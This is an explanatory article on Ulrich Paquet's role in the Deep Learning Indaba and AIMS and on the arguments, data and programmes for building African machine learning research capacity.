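# Ulrich Paquet on African participation in machine learning research

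## Who Ulrich Paquet is and where he has set out his views

Ulrich Paquet is a South African computer scientist who works for Google DeepMind, an AI research laboratory, and directs AI work at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) near Cape Town. In 2017 he helped found the Deep Learning Indaba, an organisation that runs a yearly African machine learning meeting of the same name ("indaba" is Zulu for "gathering"). He argues that Africans should produce AI research as well as receive its results, and that the continent should develop the skills for this at home.

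Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program works out its own rules from examples. A program can learn to recognise faces without being told what a face looks like, by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers on a large set of photographs are right. Deep learning does this with neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. In a 2024 talk, which Universities South Africa reported in *Universities must re-model themselves around Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Paquet explained that AI is, underneath, the arithmetic of a pocket calculator, and that a computer looking at Mickey Mouse works only from a very long series of numbers.

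Machine learning researchers make their names at conferences. In most sciences, people present work in progress at conferences and publish finished work in journals, but Shakir Mohamed (2017) explains in *Strengthening African Machine Learning* that machine learning moves too fast for that. The field's big conferences review full papers, accept only 15 to 20 percent of them and publish those permanently. Two of these conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and NeurIPS, come up repeatedly in Paquet's story. NeurIPS, still called NIPS in 2016, accepted no paper that year with an author at an African research institution.

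### From Pretoria to DeepMind

Paquet wanted to be an artist. He stumbled onto machine learning in a third-year course at the University of Pretoria, according to the biography printed with Herman Engelbrecht's *The Deep Learning Indaba Report*. He took a master's degree in computer science there and finished a doctorate at Cambridge in April 2007, on using probability to infer what cannot be observed directly. A Commonwealth Scholarship paid for his studies at Cambridge. Mohamed, another South African, held the same scholarship, and the two became close friends during those student years, according to iAfrica.

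He then worked in industry, starting at Imense, a small British company that built face recognition and image search. He moved to Microsoft in 2010, where his main job, according to MyBroadband's *The South African AI researcher* (2025), was designing the system that recommended products to Xbox One owners. In 2015 he joined VocalIQ, a Cambridge start-up working on spoken dialogue, which Apple bought the same year. He joined DeepMind in April 2016.

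His best-known research there concerns AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. He and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik used it to study how small changes to the rules would alter chess played at a superhuman level. Norway Summit's speaker page, *AlphaZero, chess, and self-learning systems*, also mentions research on how the program represents human chess concepts, and describes him as co-directing the Indaba "in his spare time".

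Paquet talks about building research in Africa as someone who left. He went abroad for his doctorate and moved back to South Africa for work sixteen years after finishing it. He opened his 2024 talk to South African university leaders by telling them that he had never worked in a university as such, only in start-up companies, although by then he was teaching AI to students at Stellenbosch and AIMS.

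### How the Indaba began

Paquet described the founding in an interview with Engelbrecht, a researcher at Stellenbosch University who had attended the first meeting. *SIGMM Records*, a multimedia research newsletter, published the interview on 20 December 2017.

South African machine learning researchers had dreamed for some time of bringing ICML to their country. The subject came up again at NIPS at the end of 2016, when Paquet and Mohamed told each other to "find a way to make something happen in 2017". Stephan Gouws, a South African at Google, and George Konidaris, a professor at Brown University in the United States, had been thinking about something similar. In January or February, Paquet got to know Benjamin Rosman of the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a South African state research body, by email, and within a day the two were making plans. The group settled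 on a summer school, which Paquet thought was a better investment in South African machine learning than a visiting conference. In February, Mohamed asked Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, for funding. Hassabis was "incredibly supportive", Paquet said, and that got the project started. Gouws came up with the school's name.

Gouws gave Engelbrecht much the same account, except that he said the conversation between Paquet and Mohamed began early in 2017. iAfrica's profile adds a motive that Paquet does not mention in his answers, which is that the two friends were often among the only Africans at international AI conferences.

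The organisers originally planned master classes for 40 students and had no idea whether anyone would apply. More than 700 people did, so Paquet and his colleagues looked for the largest lecture hall they could find, which held 300. The meeting ran from 10 to 15 September 2017 at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, with summer-school-style lectures, practical programming sessions, and the posters and recruitment stands of a big conference. Mohamed reports almost 300 participants from 22 African countries and 33 African research institutes. Engelbrecht writes in his introduction that there were more than 30 countries, which is probably a slip, since Paquet tells him "more than 20" later in the same article.

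Eight people organised the first Indaba. Three worked in London, Paquet and Mohamed at DeepMind and Gouws at Google. The other five worked in South Africa: Rosman, Vukosi Marivate and Nyalleng Moorosi at the CSIR, Willie Brink at Stellenbosch, and Richard Klein at the University of the Witwatersrand. The advisory board included Konidaris, Nando de Freitas of DeepMind, and Bubacarr Bah, who held a research chair at AIMS. When asked why the meeting took place in South Africa, Paquet said that all the original organisers were South African and cared about their own country's development. He added that they also wanted to reach beyond South Africa, and that the first Indaba was "essentially an experiment".

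The Indaba stayed in South Africa for 2018, at Stellenbosch, and moved to Nairobi in 2019. The pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting, and there was none in 2021. The Indaba has since met in Tunis (2022), Accra (2023), Dakar (2024), Kigali (2025) and Lagos (2026), where Pan-Atlantic University hosted it from 2 to 7 August. Since 2018, volunteers in individual countries have also run smaller meetings, called IndabaX, with the Indaba's support.

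### AIMS and his present posts

AIMS South Africa is a small residential institute in Muizenberg, on the coast near Cape Town. About 90 students from across Africa live and study there for a year and leave with a master's degree in mathematical science. Visiting lecturers do much of the teaching, and ITWeb Brainstorm lists visitors from Cambridge, Tokyo, Leeds, Hawaii, Ghana and Rwanda. In the March 2026 block, for example, a researcher from the AI company InstaDeep taught reinforcement learning (training a program by trial, error and reward) while a lecturer from the University of Ghana taught mathematical software. Students choose between two streams, classical mathematics and the AI for Science master's, which Google DeepMind funds and which took its first students in September 2023.

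Paquet moved to Cape Town that year to run the institute. Tech Economy reported at the time that he would lead the new programme as executive director until 2027 and keep his affiliation with DeepMind. He gave up the directorship early. Karin-Therese Howell, a Stellenbosch mathematician who had been academic director at AIMS, succeeded him on 1 December 2025, as AIMS South Africa (2025) announced. *Prof Karin-Therese Howell appointed Director of AIMS-SA*, a notice from NITheCS, South Africa's national institute for theoretical and computational sciences, describes him as "stepping down". Neither notice gives a reason.

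But he stayed at AIMS. AIMS South Africa's *DHET and Google Advance AI Skills Through Landmark Partnership* (2026) gives his title as AI Director. He also leads its AI Research Foundations project, which helps African lecturers teach a free university-level course from Google DeepMind and University College London on language models. The project's team page, AIMS South Africa's *Meet the team*, also lists him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind and co-director of the Indaba, and the programme for an AIMS South Africa workshop in June 2026 lists all three titles. Some older web profiles still call him director of the institute.

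The title "co-director" needs a small qualification, because a board of trustees oversees the legal affairs of the Indaba, a non-profit company registered in England and Wales. Mohamed chairs the board and Paquet is a member, according to the Deep Learning Indaba's *2026 Organisers* page. Paquet has been a trustee since 18 September 2023, according to the Charity Commission's register entry for Deep Learning Indaba Limited.

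Google is involved in nearly all of this. DeepMind employs Paquet, its head backed the first Indaba, and it pays for 40 scholarships a year in the AI for Science stream. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, supports the lecturer training, and Google Research lists itself and DeepMind as sponsors of the Lagos meeting. This does not make Paquet's arguments wrong, but when he praises one of these programmes in an announcement, it is usually something his employer paid for.

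### What he has said, and where

Paquet has written little about African participation under his own name alone. The interview with Engelbrecht is the longest statement that is plainly his. His answers contain a bulleted list and a smiley face, so he may well have typed them himself. He explains how the Indaba began and what the organisers wanted from it: teaching and mentoring, a research community, an end to isolation, and some effect on government policy. In the most pointed passage, he criticises the way South Africa rewards research.

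Paquet's fuller arguments are in documents he shares with others. Mohamed alone signed the July 2017 blog post that announced the first meeting, *Strengthening African Machine Learning*, using the name Shakir. The outcomes report from that November has the same title, so the two are easy to confuse. Mohamed was also the report's principal author, and it lists Paquet as one of the eight organisers. The call for Africans to be "owners, shapers and contributors" of advances in AI comes from the report. Paquet supported that call as an organiser, but it would be wrong to quote the words as his.

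He has a stronger claim to *Together We Build African Artificial Intelligence*, the report on the second Indaba (Mohamed, Paquet and Moorosi, 2019), because he is one of its three corresponding authors. However, a leadership group of thirteen signed the opening message, and nothing in the report shows who drafted which part.

His statements from AIMS are his own but short. When the institute announced the AI for Science master's in February 2023, AIMS South Africa (2023) quoted his hope that "many more students in Africa can be involved in pioneering research". His director's message in the AIMS South Africa annual report for 2023 is warmer. It describes graduates singing and dancing in the street, and ends with the word "Siyakhula" (we are growing). In January 2026 AIMS joined the FATE Foundation, a Nigerian non-profit, in a programme to train lecturers in four countries, and in the announcement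 AIMS South Africa (2026) quoted Paquet as saying that the AI Research Foundations course exists "to broaden participation in AI research". In these statements he speaks as an official launching something, and he asserts the case for participation without arguing for it.

The talks are recorded mainly in other people's summaries. The most detailed is a report of his October 2024 talk to South African university leaders, which was about universities. Paquet thought their present business model might be obsolete within two decades, because the course material is already free online. He was less enthusiastic about online courses themselves, because they suit people who can already organise their own study. He said that 80 percent of those who finish one have a bachelor's degree. He wanted curricula redesigned from scratch, through open competitions if necessary. Africa comes up only at the end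 of the report, where he hopes that people there "will be ready and equipped" for what is coming.

Two talks from 2026 are closer to the subject. On 30 March he addressed vice-chancellors at the Times Higher Education Africa Universities Summit in Nairobi. According to the AIMS South Africa newsletter for March 2026, he called for a surge in "localized AI research" to drive the continent's economic growth and presented the free course along with new toolkits for lecturers. This is his own institute's summary, so the wording may not be his. Jama (2026), writing for the University of the Free State, quotes him from a talk to the university's senate. Paquet borrowed a line from the physicist Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", and offered making things as the cure for anxiety about AI. That line is probably the shortest statement of his position on record.

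He has also talked at length on two podcasts, both of which have show notes but no transcript. The notes to iAfrikan's *Ulrich Paquet On AI Winter To A Bright African Future* (2024), recorded at the Accra Indaba the year before, list a history of AI in South Africa, including a dormant period, and some stories about the Xbox. The notes to Tettegah's *Google DeepMind on Equipping African AI Researchers of the Future* (2026) describe a conversation about the free course. Their only quotation, "AI systems reflect those who build them", is from the other guest, Sepehr Hejazi Moghadam of Google.org, though it sounds like a summary of the whole case for African participation. Recordings from the Indaba add little on this question. The Deep Learning Indaba's 2018 programme, for instance, lists Paquet as helping to teach a practical session on the basics of machine learning.

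Neither his written statements nor the reports of his talks contain a view on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments should regulate it.

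## Why Africans should help to make AI and not only use it

Neither Paquet nor the Indaba's reports set out the case for African AI research as a formal argument. Pieced together from his statements and theirs, it goes roughly like this:

1. Almost nobody at an African institution takes part in the research that produces new AI methods.
2. People who only receive a technology get tools that others built with other problems and other users in mind.
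3. Researchers in Africa would take on problems, notice faults and make discoveries that researchers elsewhere miss.
4. So Africans should do AI research themselves, as well as use its results.

The first premise can be checked by counting. Most of the disagreement is about the third, because it combines several separate claims. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone, since someone could accept all three and still think that Africa should put its money into people who are good at applying AI from elsewhere.

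### The missing continent

The Indaba's organisers found no paper accepted at NIPS 2016 with an author at an African research institution, and still found none when they went back ten years. The 2016 papers had more than 150 authors in the United Kingdom and more than 1,000 at American institutions, according to Mohamed's report on the first meeting.

NIPS supplied the data, which Vukosi Marivate, one of the organisers, described in a blog note, *NIPS Authors 2006* (2017). The country names were not standardised, so his team had to check some against the original papers. NIPS mostly recorded the country of an author's institution, but in a few cases it used the author's own country. The data probably covered all authors, although Marivate says they give the countries of "corresponding authors", which usually means the one author per paper who handles enquiries. Counting only those authors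 would be a serious flaw, because it would leave out African co-authors further down the list. But NIPS accepted only 568 papers in 2016, by the later count of Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025), so the more than 1,000 American authors in the data cannot all have been corresponding authors.

Mohamed calls his report's question "highly simplified". The report covers only accepted papers at one conference and leaves out Africans working abroad, an important group. Tempest van Schaik, a South African working in Britain, wrote in Microsoft's *Deep Learning Indaba 2018* that the fellow Africans she did meet at scientific conferences usually worked abroad. Paquet was at DeepMind in London at the time, so a NIPS paper of his would have counted as British.

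The organisers found hope in India, which they took as proof that a country can change its position. Indian institutions had no accepted papers in 2006 either, but a decade later they had about 20 authors a year. The organisers noted that China had risen even faster. India's rise does show that a country need not stay at zero, but they do not explain in the report how it happened, and 20 authors is still tiny next to the American figure.

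### Exclusion, capacity or habit

A count of zero could mean that the conference shut Africans out, that few people in Africa were able to do this kind of research, or that Africans did the research but published it elsewhere.

Exclusion is hard to establish from these data because nobody counted submissions. If every paper had a 15 percent chance of acceptance, there would be about a 4 percent chance that 20 submissions would all be rejected. So over a decade, either African groups rarely submitted papers or their papers did much worse than average. Biased reviewing could explain worse results, but so could isolation and a lack of experienced supervisors. The organisers blamed skills shortages, low confidence, tight funding, poor infrastructure and weak public policy, which are mostly matters of capacity.

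There is something to the third explanation as well. *Africa-Papers* (2026) catalogues about 1.5 million open-access papers from African institutions, in all subjects, and states that most high-impact African research appears in international journals. A researcher in that system has little reason to aim at a machine learning conference. In *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on language technology for African languages, the University of Pretoria leads all institutions with 53 papers. None of that would show up in a count of NIPS papers from 2016. (Carnegie Mellon in the United States and Saarland in Germany come next, with 44 and 38, so even research on African languages happens to a large extent outside Africa.)

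Albert Kahira, who helped set up the Indaba's publication track, puts the point more sharply in *The Missing Continent*: "This continent was never missing, we were just looking in the wrong place" (Kahira, 2024). As evidence, he cites the Indaba's first call for short papers, in 2023, which drew over 80 submissions, most of which got very good reviews. This shows that people were doing research, but not how their work would have fared at NeurIPS, because the Indaba was reviewing for a different purpose and wanted to encourage first-time authors.

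Publishing habits probably explain only part of the gap. Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly a seventh of the world's people but produced 0.83 percent of all AI publications between 2013 and 2024, as Techweez (2026) reports from Stanford University's AI Index. North Africa does better, though the index's figure of 4.27 percent also includes the Middle East. These figures cover every kind of publication, so the choice of venue cannot account for them.

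### "Organic" papers

Paquet wanted to change these publishing habits. In the 2017 interview in SIGMM Records, he said that "organic South African papers" had appeared that year for the first time at ICML and at UAI, a smaller conference on reasoning under uncertainty. He wanted the next ones to appear at NIPS and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and after that in *Nature*. He said that no "organic" African paper on AI had appeared in any of those three.

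Paquet did not define "organic", but he probably meant work that people at African institutions had done themselves, not a foreign team's paper with one African name on it. If so, his standard was stricter than the one used for the NIPS count, since a single African-affiliated author among ten would have ended the run of zeros without making the paper organic.

Paquet gave two reasons for aiming to publish at conferences such as NeurIPS. He called them "the most competitive playing field" and complained that South Africa's funding rules gave researchers too little credit for entering it. He also argued that the barrier to entry is so high that "one has to collaborate". African research groups were small and cut off from one another, and a target that none of them could reach alone would push them to work together.

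### The count since 2016

Mohamed and colleagues list two papers in the main programme of NeurIPS 2018 that were written entirely at African institutions, which they believe were the first. One, by Ofir Marom and Benjamin Rosman, was about transferring what a program has learned to new tasks. The other, by Arnu Pretorius and three colleagues, was about how to set a neural network's starting values when its signals are noisy. Both came from South African groups that held a joint retreat after the 2018 Indaba, but the retreat can't have produced the papers, because NeurIPS takes submissions months before the Indaba meets.

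Pretorius later led a reinforcement learning team in Cape Town for the AI company InstaDeep. At NeurIPS 2025, the team presented a paper on letting a trained program search through possible actions for a short time before it acts, which improved performance by up to 126 percent with 30 seconds of extra computing. The paper was one of 77 chosen for a talk from 21,575 submissions. One of its lead authors, Daniel Rajaonarivelomanantsoa, had taken the AI for Science master's at AIMS. When he had to return to Madagascar because of his student visa, he kept working from Antananarivo by connecting remotely to the company's computers. IT News Africa's *Madagascar Student's Journey to NeurIPS Success Powered by Google Support* (2025) calls him the first Africa-based researcher to earn such a slot, but the article is promotional, so this claim deserves some caution. InstaDeep's *NeurIPS 2025* (2025)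 confirms the talk and says it was the company's first at NeurIPS.

These are individual successes, and nobody seems to have repeated the Indaba's count for 2025 or 2026. The nearest substitute is a table Bakhtiarifard and colleagues compiled from conference websites and a public reviewing platform. They sorted countries into the World Bank's income groups and split each paper equally among its institutions, so a paper from two American universities and one Kenyan university adds a third of a paper to Kenya's group. The percentages below leave out papers whose country they could not identify.

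| Income group | NeurIPS 2016 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 533.5 (94.5%) | 2,950.9 (69.5%) |
| Upper-middle | 23.8 (4.2%) | 1,248.6 (29.4%) |
| Lower-middle | 7.0 (1.2%) | 41.4 (1.0%) |
| Low | 0.0 (0%) | 2.5 (0.1%) |
| Unknown | 3.6 | 1,042.6 |

These figures group countries by income, so they don't count African papers separately. South Africa is in the upper-middle group, where China publishes far more, and Kenya and Nigeria are in the lower-middle group with India. But most low-income countries are African, and the low-income group as a whole contributed the equivalent of two and a half papers to NeurIPS in 2025. The low and lower-middle groups combined published six times as many papers there in 2025 as in 2016, but their share fell from 1.2 to 1.0 percent because the conference grew even faster. Their share was similar at the field's other two big conferences, ICML 2025 (1.3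 percent) and ICLR 2026 (1.0 percent). Work of unknown origin makes up a fifth of the 2025 NeurIPS papers and hardly any of the 2016 ones, which is a real weakness in the comparison.

Author counts are consistent with this. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 authors from China and 9,058 from the United States. No African country is in the top eight, where Australia is last with 455. Sallan (2026), in *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, concludes from a map that Africa is "excluded" from the AI race, but that is too strong, because he had records for only 504 of about 3,700 papers and could easily have missed a few African ones.

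The first premise therefore needs rewording, because Africa is no longer absent from the top conferences, though its share is still very small. Africa has also created more of its own places to publish. The 2025 Indaba had 277 research posters, up from 157 at the first Indaba, and published its first full peer-reviewed proceedings, with 19 papers, according to Deep Learning Indaba's *DLI Impact Report 2025* (2026). NeurIPS has added an Africa in AI workshop to its programme for the first time in 2026, as Cintas, Sahni and colleagues (2026) announced in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Affinity Events*.

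### Receivers, owners and local problems

The second premise comes from Mohamed's 2017 report, where he complains that Africans "continue to be receivers" of advances made in richer countries. This is why he calls for "owners, shapers and contributors", three words he had also used in his blog post announcing the meeting.

Being a receiver is not obviously bad, since most countries import most of their technology and do well out of it when it suits them. "Contributor", "shaper" and "owner" also mean different things. Publishing papers makes someone a contributor, but whether it makes anyone a shaper or an owner is a separate question about power. The complaint needs evidence that imported AI serves Africans badly, and for that the report turns to local problems. Its first example is a program that researchers had trained to spot root disease in cassava, a staple crop, using photographs from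 cheap mobile phones. Another is a text-message service in Zambia that used machine learning to answer questions about HIV faster.

Both are good uses of AI, but neither clearly needs new AI research. Recognising disease in a photograph is a standard task once someone has collected and labelled enough pictures of sick plants. That work takes local knowledge and solid technical skill, which is a reason to train people, though not necessarily a reason for them to publish at NeurIPS.

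Languages are a better example, because standard tools often fail on them. The Indaba's 2026 award notices describe several cases. Chad has 123 languages, and existing digital tools cover two of them. Abdel-aziz Harane Abounounou's project there has collected more than 68,000 transcribed recordings in 16 dialects of the Sara family, because nobody could build speech recognition without such recordings. Yorùbá makes up 0.008 percent of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web text used to train language models. With so little data, some problems need new methods. Everlyn Chimoto's doctoral thesis includes a method for discarding half of a translation system's training data while keeping 92 percent of the system's performance.

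Even so, serving local needs calls for different priorities than meeting Paquet's target. Abounounou's recordings could matter a great deal to about 4 million speakers without leading to a NeurIPS paper. The InstaDeep paper that did so well at NeurIPS didn't address a particularly African problem. Someone who cares mainly about local problems should want many competent practitioners and a smaller number of researchers for the cases where existing methods fail.

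### Whether varied teams catch bias

Another reason given in Mohamed's report is algorithmic bias, where systems treat some groups worse than others. The report cites a tool for predicting re-offending that was biased against black people, and image software that had picked up sexist associations. It calls a more diverse group of scientists "the first step" to avoiding such systems and says Africans have "a critical role" in detecting them.

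The report gives no evidence for that step. Two later studies show who is missing from the research, but neither compares the systems that varied and uniform teams build. According to *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of published research on AI bias, 1,145 authors in the United States contributed to 389 papers, against 64 authors and 25 papers for India, the strongest of the underrepresented countries. Africa is among the regions far behind. In *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026), people working in Africa make up an average of 0.7 percent of language-technology researchers on fairness-related topics and 0.2 percent on other topics. Every percentage in its table is an even number, which suggests about 50 researchers per topic, so those averages may rest on one or two people.

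A plausible mechanism is that people notice errors they know how to look for. Hellina Hailu Nigatu, another of the Indaba's 2026 award winners, studied gender bias in machine translation for Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya. She built the tests in those languages instead of adapting English ones, and paid seven Ethiopian women students to work on them as researchers. A team without Amharic speakers would have struggled to do this. But such knowledge is specific, and knowing Amharic would not help anyone find the fault in an American court's tool for predicting re-offending. Nigatu also works at Trinity College Dublin, so her project is more direct evidence for including Africans in AI research than for doing the research in Africa.

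### Scientific discovery

Paquet gave the reason that is most clearly his own in 2023, when the AI for Science master's was launched. In the announcement carried by Tech Economy, he said that groundbreaking science was already happening in Africa, particularly in epidemiology and cosmology, and that AI was speeding it up. He hoped local students would "contribute to the scientific discoveries that are yet to come". His DeepMind colleague Obum Ekeke gave a different reason in the same article, saying that fixing Africa's underrepresentation was "the right thing to do" and critical if AI was to benefit everyone.

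Paquet argues that the rest of the world is missing out on discoveries. His argument doesn't depend on Africans being wronged or having special insight into bias. AIMS (2023) gave two examples: the Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio telescope partly in South Africa, and the first detection of the Beta and Omicron variants of Covid-19, also in South Africa.

The examples show that Africa has strong science for AI to help with. They are a weaker argument for making AI, because an astronomer who uses a neural network to sort radio signals is still mostly a user of it. Paquet called AI "a tool" in that statement. Users can become makers when difficult scientific data forces them to invent new methods, and Mohamed expected in his report that the telescope would advance machine learning this way. But the telescope is an international project, and researchers abroad can work on its data too.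 Having it nearby helps African AI research only if people there have the training and time to use it.

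## How to build research capacity in Africa and keep it there

Paquet wanted the first Indaba to be a summer school because people "parachute in and out" of a big conference "without properly investing in education", as he put it in SIGMM Records. Stephan Gouws similarly said in his own answers that experts fly in, discuss the latest work and fly away, and the local community gains little.

Paquet still wanted the excitement of a conference, with parties, debates and poster sessions alongside the "high-octane teaching". A week-long school shares a conference's weakness to a lesser degree, because its foreign lecturers also go home at the end. To leave something behind, the organisers put the lectures and coding exercises online, started a mailing list that soon had almost 1,000 members, and planned the smaller IndabaX meetings to maintain momentum.

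### The week in Johannesburg

The meeting was planned for 40 students but grew to almost 300 people, chosen from nearly 750 applicants. Mohamed reports that three organisers made the selection. They asked applicants to rate their own calculus, linear algebra and programming, and to explain what they hoped to gain. They tried not to look at CVs or ask for references, which they thought could bias the selection. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers had priority, followed by master's students and then undergraduates, and people from industry could take at most 70 places. The organisers relied heavily on the personal statements, which Mohamed admits can favour people with a strong command of English.

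Eighteen speakers, some African and some from abroad, took the participants from the basics to current research in five days. The 157 posters covered subjects from malaria diagnosis to the structure of large prime numbers. The speakers secretly judged the posters and picked 37 prize-winners, two of whom won trips to NIPS.

The budget for a planned 350 people was R1,594,324, or about $118,000. Almost three-quarters of it went on events and catering. Students paid no registration fee, and R313,255 went on travel and accommodation for those who needed it. Mohamed says 70 students received this support, but his breakdown by nationality adds up to 80: 66 South Africans, ten Batswana, two Malagasy, one Namibian and one Zimbabwean. On either count, most of the travel money went to South Africans, though the meeting was for all of Africa. Mohamed calls this "problematic" and blames the budget.

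The organisers have since largely fixed that problem. Deep Learning Indaba's latest report, *Urunana Impact Report* (2026), counts 390 travel grants for the 988 people who came to Kigali in 2025. Getting in has become slightly harder, with about three applicants per place, up from two and a half in 2017.

### After the master's degree

Training a researcher usually takes a doctorate, which a week of lectures can't replace. The 2017 applications suggested that few Africans were getting that far. Many applicants were master's students, fewer were doctoral students and fewer still had gone on to postdoctoral work. Mohamed says the reasons were unclear. The pattern is also weak evidence of a shortage, since an introductory school naturally attracts more beginners than experienced researchers.

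But the participants described a shortage of supervisors that would produce this pattern. Many had no one to supervise them or didn't know where to look. One wrote that in their department "knowledgeable faculty just don't exist". The shortage also perpetuates itself, because with few supervisors, few students take doctorates, which leaves few supervisors for the next group. Academics were scarce at the Indaba too, and one warned the organisers that funding to attend would be hard to find in future.

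The Indaba has tried to fill some of the gap with volunteers. It arranged 135 pairs of mentors and mentees in 2025, of which 54 supported teams in a competition for project ideas and 20 helped authors prepare papers. Some participants told the organisers that they had found a thesis supervisor through the Indaba, which matters more than the number of pairs. A volunteer mentor can read a draft and suggest what to try next, but can't usually pay a student for three years or award a degree. The isolation that Paquet wanted to end also remains. AfriDSAI's *Our Impact*, a page from the University of Pretoria's institute for data science and AI, describes many African researchers as still working alone, without networks or resources.

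### What South Africa paid for

Paquet complained in 2017 that the South African government's performance measures did "not rightly reward collaboration" in AI, or papers at the top conferences. According to Mohamed's report, universities earned money for publications, but the payment for each paper was divided by the number of institutions behind it. The CSIR went further and divided the credit among individual authors when it considered promotions. Institutions also favoured journals over conferences.

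Dividing the payment seems fair, since the state would otherwise pay several times for one paper. It does no harm when collaboration is easy, because three universities that write three papers together each earn three thirds of a payment, the same as if each had written one paper alone. But if they pool their efforts to write one very good paper, each earns only a third. Paquet thought that small African groups could get into NIPS only by pooling their efforts in this way, so the rule penalised the kind of work he wanted. Working with a foreign partner made things worse for a South African university, because the partner's share of the payment was lost.

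Changing these rules was one of the nine recommendations in Mohamed's report. The Indaba's 2025 impact report doesn't mention the rules, but they may still have changed, so the 2017 complaint may not describe South African policy today.

### A year in Muizenberg

The AI for Science master's, which Paquet returned to South Africa to lead, invests much more in each student. According to Tech Economy, DeepMind promised up to $4.5 million over four years for up to 160 students, 40 at a time. The original grant runs through the 2026–27 academic year.

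Applicants must be citizens of an African country and, according to AIMS South Africa's *Take the next step*, must live in Africa when they apply. AIMS South Africa's *Application process* makes an exception for people displaced by war. The scholarship pays for flights, tuition, a room at the institute, medical insurance and a stipend of R2,200 a month. Olivier Mahumawon Adjagba, a graduate from Benin, said in Ekeke's post *A new generation of African talent brings cutting-edge AI to scientific challenges* that he could not have afforded the degree without the scholarship.

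The teaching is broad. Students spend ten weeks on seven foundation courses and then choose 11 of 18 shorter ones over the next 18 weeks, according to AIMS South Africa's *Study in Cape Town, South Africa*. They finish with a research project of about 12 weeks. In the first class, which graduated in 2024, Adjagba wanted to predict the spread of dengue fever. Annette Dariose Diffo Mboudjiho, from Cameroon, hoped to use data from the Square Kilometre Array to extract faint signals from the early universe. The class that started in September 2025 had 39 students, only eight of them women, according to AIMS South Africa (2025).

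Twelve weeks is enough for students to find out whether they like research, but rarely enough to produce a paper for NeurIPS. The 2017 report found the shortage after the master's degree, whereas this programme produces more people with master's degrees. They may be better prepared for a doctorate than earlier students were, particularly because DeepMind's researchers mentor them and they get computing time for experiments, but they still need universities to offer them doctoral places. DeepMind has paid for some postgraduate study elsewhere, and Ekeke counts more than 40 scholarships at three other African universities since 2020. That is not many over several years, and the total includes master's students.

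### What each costs

The Indaba's 2017 budget came to about $340 for each of the 350 planned participants. The master's, at $4.5 million for 160 students, comes to about $28,000 per student, which would pay for more than 80 people to spend a week at the Indaba.

Neither figure covers the full cost, because the speakers at the first Indaba found their own travel funding, the University of the Witwatersrand provided the halls and waived its administration fees, and the organisers worked unpaid. Mohamed estimated that covering the missing items, including travel for 30 more African students, would have brought the total to $171,000, or nearly $490 per person. He also expected a larger meeting to cost more per person. One for 700 people would have cost $396,000, or about $570 each, because it would need a different venue and bring more people from abroad.

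The $28,000 excludes the time of the DeepMind employees who act as mentors, as well as the buildings and staff that AIMS already had. But it includes start-up costs and equipment that should outlast the first students. The figure would be higher if some of the 160 places stayed empty.

The Indaba cost around $55 per person per day, surprisingly close to the master's, which costs around $90 including a room for everyone. So the degree is expensive mainly because it is long, and the choice between them depends on how many people need a year of teaching and how many need only encouragement. The Indaba can show hundreds of people what research is like, but for someone who already wants to do research and lacks the mathematics, another week of lectures would be a poor substitute for the degree.

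### Teaching the teachers

AI Research Foundations is meant to reach more students by starting with their lecturers. In its eight courses, students build a small language model from scratch, learn how it turns text into numbers, adapt it to new tasks and finally use it in a working application. In *Broadening advanced AI education across Africa*, Eusebe and Yeh (2026) announced $4 million from Google.org for lecturer training and teaching materials. The money went to AIMS's partner, the FATE Foundation. Paquet's Nairobi talk to vice-chancellors was about this programme.

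The plan is to train lecturers at 30 universities in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa between 2026 and 2028. AIMS South Africa's *Empowering Universities to Lead Africa's AI Future* explains that most African universities lack the staff and up-to-date curriculum to teach advanced AI well, so students who want to build a language model often have nowhere nearby to learn. Data Science Africa's *Google DeepMind AI Research Foundations curriculum with DSA* describes a separate plan to teach the same material through 15 partner universities in 11 countries.

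If all of Google.org's money goes to the 30 universities, each will get about $133,000. That would be good value if their lecturers taught the course to hundreds of students a year, but not if they taught it once and went back to their old syllabus. It is too early to know which will happen.

This approach fits Paquet's reservations about online courses, because a lecturer can help students who struggle to study alone. But a lecturer who can teach a standard course on language models may not be able to supervise a doctorate on them, and the 2017 participants lacked supervisors. The programme is more likely to send better prepared students towards research than to provide supervisors for them.

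The project does at least employ some people AIMS has trained. AIMS South Africa lists Yassir Aladdin, the project's technical lead, as a Google DeepMind scholar, the title it gives to students on the AI for Science master's. The project's manager, Michael Alummoottil, was a teaching assistant at AIMS in 2025 and is also a doctoral researcher at University College London.

### Brain drain

All of this could end up supplying trained people to laboratories in London and California, which worried the organisers from the start. Much of the first Indaba's funding came from abroad and many of its visiting speakers worked for large technology companies, so Mohamed feared participants would conclude that "one must leave the continent" to have an important career. Ten of the 14 sponsors he names were South African organisations, which the organisers had sought out, but DeepMind was still the largest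 sponsor. He proposed a careers fair for the following years, with banks, mining and telecommunications companies, start-ups, charities and universities.

A careers fair helps people who don't know that local jobs exist, but not those who know about them and find the pay or the research better elsewhere. Mohamed's larger hope was that a "critical mass of expertise" in Africa would ease the problem. It could, since skilled people can start companies and research groups that hire others, but they need money to do it.

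Paquet does not appear to have stated a position on brain drain. His programmes take people who live in Africa, teach them there and try to improve African universities, so he presumably thinks that nobody should have to leave to learn. That doesn't mean he thinks nobody should leave. The eligibility rules for the master's restrict where students come from, but not where they go afterwards, and his own career doesn't make him an obvious advocate of staying in Africa.

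#### Where the graduates go

AIMS (2026) puts "retention within Africa" at 74 percent on a poster about its network, which has more than 4,100 alumni. AIMS South Africa's *AIMS SA centre fact sheet 2024* (2024) reports that over 70 percent remain on the continent. The 70 percent is probably an old figure carried over rather than a new measurement, because the fact sheet also gives the number of alumni as just over 2,000, and AIMS was already claiming 2,500 in early 2023.

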